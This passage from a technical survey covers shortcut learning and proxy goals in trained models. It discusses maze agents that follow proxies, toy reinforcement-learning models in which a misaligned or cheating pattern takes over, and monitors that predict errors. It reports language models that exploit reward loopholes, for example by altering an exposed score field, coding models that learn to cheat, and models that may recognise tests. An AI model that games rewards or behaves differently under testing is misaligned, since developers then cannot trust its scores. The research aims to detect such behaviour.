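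Always answering "landbird" was itself a shortcut, and it distorted the measurements of learning speed and availability. The true labels were closer to that constant answer than the background labels were, so the network seemed to learn the true labels faster, and their availability was consistently higher. But the finished network's answers were closer to the background labels, so a tester who relied on either measurement would have wrongly ranked the background below the target.

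Lim and colleagues suspect that the background eventually overtook the constant answer because the background was right 95% of the time and the constant answer only 78%, but they leave this for future work. In the meantime, a tester can remove the most obvious distortion by balancing the classes.

### Later training can reverse the balance

Park and colleagues proposed that a cue's reliability early in training shapes how much a network uses it later. Their results only partly support this. They trained a small convolutional network on textured handwritten digits, then for one more pass on data in which the texture was a strong shortcut. The first stage still affected the network's performance after the second. The network correctly classified 63.3% of images whose texture conflicted with the digit if the texture had matched the label 25% of the time in the first stage, and 12.5% if it had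 matched 75% of the time.

On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the benefit almost disappeared. The table shows the average for two networks trained from scratch.

| Match in the first stage | Conflicts right before the second stage | After one pass | After 48 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0% |

In the first row, the share of conflicts decided by texture rose from 6.8% to 82.7% after a single pass of fine-tuning, so a win rate measured beforehand would not have predicted the model's later behaviour. This second stage was deliberately full of shortcuts, and ordinary fine-tuning may change win rates less, but a developer who updates a model after testing it can't assume that the old win rates still hold.

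Ordinary performance scores may not reveal a change in which proxy dominates. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports experiments in which language models were trained with reinforcement learning in environments with loopholes. In one, a model could raise its score on an automatic metric by copying text. In another, it could alter an exposed field that contained its score. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes while their ordinary task scores stayed the same or improved. In several cases, exploits learned through reinforcement learning were also harder to remove than those learned by imitating another model.

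### How many conflicts an agent needs to see

For agents, Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how often the proxy and the true goal must conflict in training before the agent learns the true goal. They used three maze games. In the first, the cheese usually lay in the top-left corner, so the proxy was "go to the corner". In the second, it usually lay on a dish, so the proxy was "go to the dish". The third was the game of keys and chests. They varied the share of training levels with a conflict from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the agents only on levels with a conflict.

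With ordinary training on a fixed mixture, the agents for the corner game and the key game pursued the proxy unless at least about 10% of training levels were conflicts. In the dish game, about 1% was enough, and training for much longer lowered this threshold slightly. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough. A percentage that is enough for one simple game may therefore be too low for another.

In the alternative they tested, an adversary picks the training levels with the highest *regret*, which is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's return. An agent that goes to the corner regardless of where the cheese is has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it is elsewhere, so the adversary will keep picking levels with the cheese outside the corner.

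In the ideal case, training to minimise worst-case regret guarantees good behaviour in deployment. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training brings worst-case regret down to ε, the agent's regret is at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the deployment mixture. Ordinary training offers no such guarantee. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if conflicts are rare enough in training, it can produce an agent whose average shortfall in deployment exceeds β · C, where β is the share of conflicts in deployment and C is a minimum loss per conflict. With β = 0.3 and C = 0.6, the shortfall is more than 0.18. This is the same calculation as in the wolf example, with lost reward in place of errors.

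In practice, an adversary has to find the conflict levels and estimate the regret on them. In the corner game, every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels were conflicts. The best method edits levels to make similar ones and calculates the best possible return exactly. It was robust in all three games even when only 1 in 100,000 levels was a conflict. With no conflict levels in the training set, it could still succeed if its edits could create some.

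Regret can rarely be calculated exactly outside simple games. The usual estimate treats the highest return the agent has achieved on a level as the best possible. If the mouse has only ever opened one of three chests, opening one counts as optimal and the estimated regret is zero. In the key game, where the agent seldom gets high returns on conflict levels by chance, the level-editing method with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

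The approach also assumes that the reward is correct on the conflict levels, so it would not help with a model that optimizes for its grader's approval.

Some of the trained agents followed neither the target nor the proxy consistently. Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese at 122 positions in one maze. The agents reached it at a larger share of these positions when training included more conflicts between the target and the proxy, or used a more advanced method. An average over all positions would predict behaviour after deployment poorly if the cheese were more often in positions where the agents still fail.

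### Motives that earn the same reward

When two motives earn the same reward in training, which one dominates can depend on which was more common at the start. Geodesic, a research group, illustrates this with a toy model of reinforcement learning. On each attempt, the model acts on one of three patterns of thought: an ineffective one that usually fails the task, an aligned one that usually succeeds, and a misaligned one that succeeds just as often in training but usually fails outside it.

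Each pattern has a score that determines its probability, and training changes the score by:

change in score = η · (probability of the pattern) · (its reward − average reward)

The aligned and misaligned patterns have the same reward, so their updates differ only in the first factor, the pattern's current probability. Suppose the aligned pattern starts at 6%, the misaligned one at 4% and the ineffective one at 90%, and that the first two always succeed and the third always fails. The average reward is then 0.1, so the first updates to the aligned and misaligned patterns are proportional to 0.06 × 0.9 = 0.054 and 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036. The gap keeps widening, and by the time the model succeeds on 99% of attempts, the aligned pattern is at about 91% and the misaligned one at about 8%.

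If the two starting values are swapped, the success rate in training follows exactly the same curve, but the misaligned pattern ends at 91%. A developer could not tell the runs apart by watching the training reward.

In practice, training estimates the average from a limited sample of attempts, so the result depends partly on chance. Geodesic simulated runs that started with two equally common actions of equal reward. The runs ended with very different mixtures of the two, depending on which action the first few samples contained. Larger samples and smaller steps reduced this variation. A forecast for one run may therefore be poor even when the average over many runs is well known.

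A small difference in reward eventually outweighs the starting point in this model. Geodesic considers a coding model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly and can cheat on all of them, so honest work earns 0.8 on average and cheating earns 1.0. If cheating is rare at first, the model learns to solve tasks honestly, but longer training still pushes it towards cheating. A test halfway through training could therefore find mostly honest solutions in a model that would later learn to cheat.

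These are predictions from a simple model, and Geodesic presents them as such. It cites one experiment on language models in which Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) found similar learning curves, but they had built the mixture of motives themselves.

### Narrow habits and general strategies

A model that exploits a loophole may have learned either a habit specific to that task or a general strategy of seeking reward. Both give the same output on the task, but the general strategy can affect many more deployment inputs, which gives it a much higher conflict rate in the error calculation. The exploits in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* fell between the two, transferring to other tasks in structured but limited ways.

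*Physics of RL* uses another toy model to ask when the general strategy should win. On each attempt, the model either reasons about its reward or doesn't. Its expected reward in one environment is:

R = p · s + (1 − p) · l

Here p is the probability that the model reasons about reward, s is its average reward when it does, and l is its average reward when it relies on "local skill", meaning habits suited to that environment.

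Suppose p = 0.01, s = 0.6 and l = 0.4, and training raises R by adjusting the log-odds of each quantity. The gradient for p is p(1 − p)(s − l), or about 0.002. The gradient for l is (1 − p) · l(1 − l), or about 0.24, which is 120 times as large. Local skill therefore catches up while reward-seeking is still rare, and after that reasoning about reward no longer has an advantage.

Now suppose there are 100 environments, and that reasoning about reward carries over fully between them while local skill doesn't carry over at all. The pushes on p add up to about 0.2, but the push on each local skill is still 0.24. Reward-seeking now has a realistic chance of spreading before local skill catches up. *Physics of RL* finds that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to dominate. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of these two quantities.

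The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about transfer. Arithmetic skill, like reward-seeking, carries over to many environments, and a model can use it without representing a grader. If most skills transfer this well, variety gives reward-seeking less of an advantage. Reasoning about reward may also lower a model's score, for instance if training penalises long answers. The analysis also assumes that each attempt is either reward-seeking or not, although a real model could give the grader a little weight every time.

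Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, treats the question more formally. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, so researchers can compare and test arguments that had mostly been qualitative. The team checked the framework on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

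A developer can't use that prediction to determine whether a particular model seeks reward, because it describes only a tendency of training. The increase that Højmark and colleagues measured during o3's training doesn't test the prediction either, because it comes from one run in which nobody varied the range of environments. For now, the theory is useful for deciding what to look for. A developer who greatly widens the range of training environments has a reason to test for reward-seeking afterwards, even if the previous model showed little of it.

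### Predicting errors from a model's mechanisms

The forecasts described so far need a sample of deployment inputs or a guess about them. Another approach is to examine the model's internal state on each new input and predict whether its answer will be right. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

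In one task, the model has to determine whether an item's price lies between two bounds. A simple algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one, then outputs yes if both are true. The researchers used activation patching to identify the part of the activations that carries each of these intermediate values, checking that the model's answer changed as it would under the algorithm.

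Their best method, called counterfactual simulation, then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and record the part of the activations that carries the intermediate value.
2. Copy this part into the model's runs on several familiar prompts that it is known to answer correctly.
3. For each familiar prompt, work out what the algorithm would answer with the copied value, and compare this with the model's output.
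4. Use the share of matches as the predicted reliability of the answer to the new prompt.

If nine of ten outputs match, the score is 0.9. A low score suggests that the model isn't using its usual mechanism on the new prompt. The method doesn't require examples of wrong answers, but its user has to know the algorithm.

Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's own confidence and with an ordinary probe trained to recognise correct answers from activations at the end of the prompt. The table shows the probability that each method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. In the name task, the model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. The third task is MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

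| Task | Inputs | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | familiar | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Prices | different currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names | familiar | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Names | names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MMLU | familiar | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| MMLU | distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

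The ordinary probe was the best of the three on familiar price questions, but it was little better than guessing when the currency format changed. It had probably learned features that correlate with correct answers in one format but have no effect on the answer. A developer who chose a monitor by its performance on familiar inputs would have picked the wrong one.

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of ten kinds of unfamiliar input. Its advantage on MMLU was small, probably because questions on law and algebra share little except the multiple-choice format, so the researchers knew only a small part of the mechanism. Some early-layer activations had large causal effects but predicted errors poorly, likely because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly.

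The method predicts whether the usual mechanism is operating, and that mechanism could itself be a proxy. Suppose researchers applied it to the wolf classifier and identified the activations that carry "snow" as the intermediate value. On a husky in snow, the mechanism would operate as usual, so the method would wrongly predict a correct answer. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing tasks with a known algorithm and mostly changing details that shouldn't affect it. With competing proxies, the tester would have to locate each one and check which one determines the answer on conflict inputs.

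Predictions of this kind are much harder when nobody knows the mechanism. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition in which entrants examine a language model that has solved an olympiad-level mathematics problem and predict whether it will also solve altered versions. On a sample, a probe of an 8-billion-parameter model was right 58% of the time and a method based on the model's confidence was right 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures varied by 8 to 10 percentage points between subsets of the data. These predictions are too uncertain to justify trusting an answer, but they might help decide which answers to check first.

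### Monitoring what the model relies on

After deployment, a developer can watch for inputs on which the model relies on something unusual. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that classify an image together with a text, such as an X-ray and a doctor's report. The method searches for small edits to the image and the text that change the model's answer. It then measures the score for the original answer on the four combinations of original or edited image with original or edited text.

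Suppose the score is 4 with both originals, 3 with only the original image, 0 with only the original text and −1 with neither. The contributions are:

- image: 3 − (−1) = 4
- text: 0 − (−1) = 1
- interaction between them: 4 − 3 − 0 + (−1) = 0

The method flags an input if these three numbers are far from their nearest neighbours among those for a reference set of inputs. A person can then look at the edits to see which part of the image or text determined the answer.

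Hasić and colleagues planted shortcuts in a small share of the training data, including a hospital marker in 6% of a set of chest X-rays. The text accounted for 72% of the total contribution on X-rays without the marker, but the image accounted for 78% on X-rays where the model followed the marker against the other evidence. With the review threshold at 10%, the monitor flagged all of the image shortcuts, 74% of the text shortcuts, and none of the inputs without a shortcut.

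The absence of false alarms is limited evidence because each group had at most 15 inputs. Even for a group of 15, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 18%. At a looser threshold, the monitor caught 81% of the text shortcuts and wrongly flagged 4.4% of the other inputs in that dataset. If 100 of 10,000 deployment inputs involved such a shortcut, the same rates would give 81 correct flags and about 436 false ones.

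A monitor of this kind can miss the most important proxies because it flags unusual reliance, and a model that uses a shortcut for most answers relies on it routinely. The planted shortcuts were rare enough to stand out, but if a wolf classifier used the background on nearly every picture, that reliance would look normal. The monitor also treats the whole image as one source, so it can't distinguish reliance on the animal's ears from reliance on the snow. A tester could apply the same calculation separately to the animal and the background, provided that edits can change one without the other.

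The search takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one GPU, or at least five days for 10,000 inputs, so it is more practical for auditing a sample than for checking every answer before a user receives it. Running the cue detectors continuously and tracking how often they disagree takes less compute. This would show a rise in the conflict rate from 2% to 30%, but not which cue the model followed.

### Deploy, restrict, collect or retrain

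The developer should set a tolerance for each kind of conflict before seeing the results. It should depend on the harm, since misclassifying a husky matters less than missing a tumour. The forecast range for c_k · w_k then points to one of four decisions:

| Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|
| The high end of the range is below the tolerance for every important kind of conflict | Deploy, and monitor the conflict rate |
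| The forecast is too high overall, but a reliable check can identify most of the conflicts | Restrict use to the other inputs |
| The range includes the tolerance, or an important kind of conflict is untested | Collect conflict data before deciding |
| The low end is above the tolerance, and no reliable check can identify the conflicts | Retrain, then repeat the tests |

If the developer of the wolf classifier tolerates an error rate of up to 3%, they can deploy it at the first site, where the forecast range was 0.6% to 2.1%. At the ski resort, the forecast is at least 18%. A detector that sends 90% of the conflicts there to a person would reduce the conflicts that the classifier handles itself to 3% of all inputs, and its errors to 1.8%, or 2.9% if most of those remaining conflicts have heavy snow. Because 2.9% is so close to the tolerance, the developer should measure the detector's performance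 in heavy snow before relying on it.

Only tests of the finished model on representative cases where the proxies conflict can justify deploying it. High cue availability, a varied training set and a cue that a probe can read are all reasons to collect data on such conflicts, but they don't justify retraining by themselves, because the model may not use the cue. If the model may recognise when it is being tested, its measured win rates may not apply in real use, so the developer should restrict it to tasks where an error would be noticed and could be reversed.

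The developer should retrain on examples of every important kind of conflict between the proxies, raising their proportions until the unwanted proxy's win rate falls far enough. The maze results suggest that these examples may need to make up about 1% to 10% of the training data. If the unwanted proxy is the grader's approval, the developer also has to correct what the grader rewards. The developer should run a new set of conflict tests after any later fine-tuning, because a single pass over shortcut-rich data reversed which proxy dominated in the CIFAR-10 networks.
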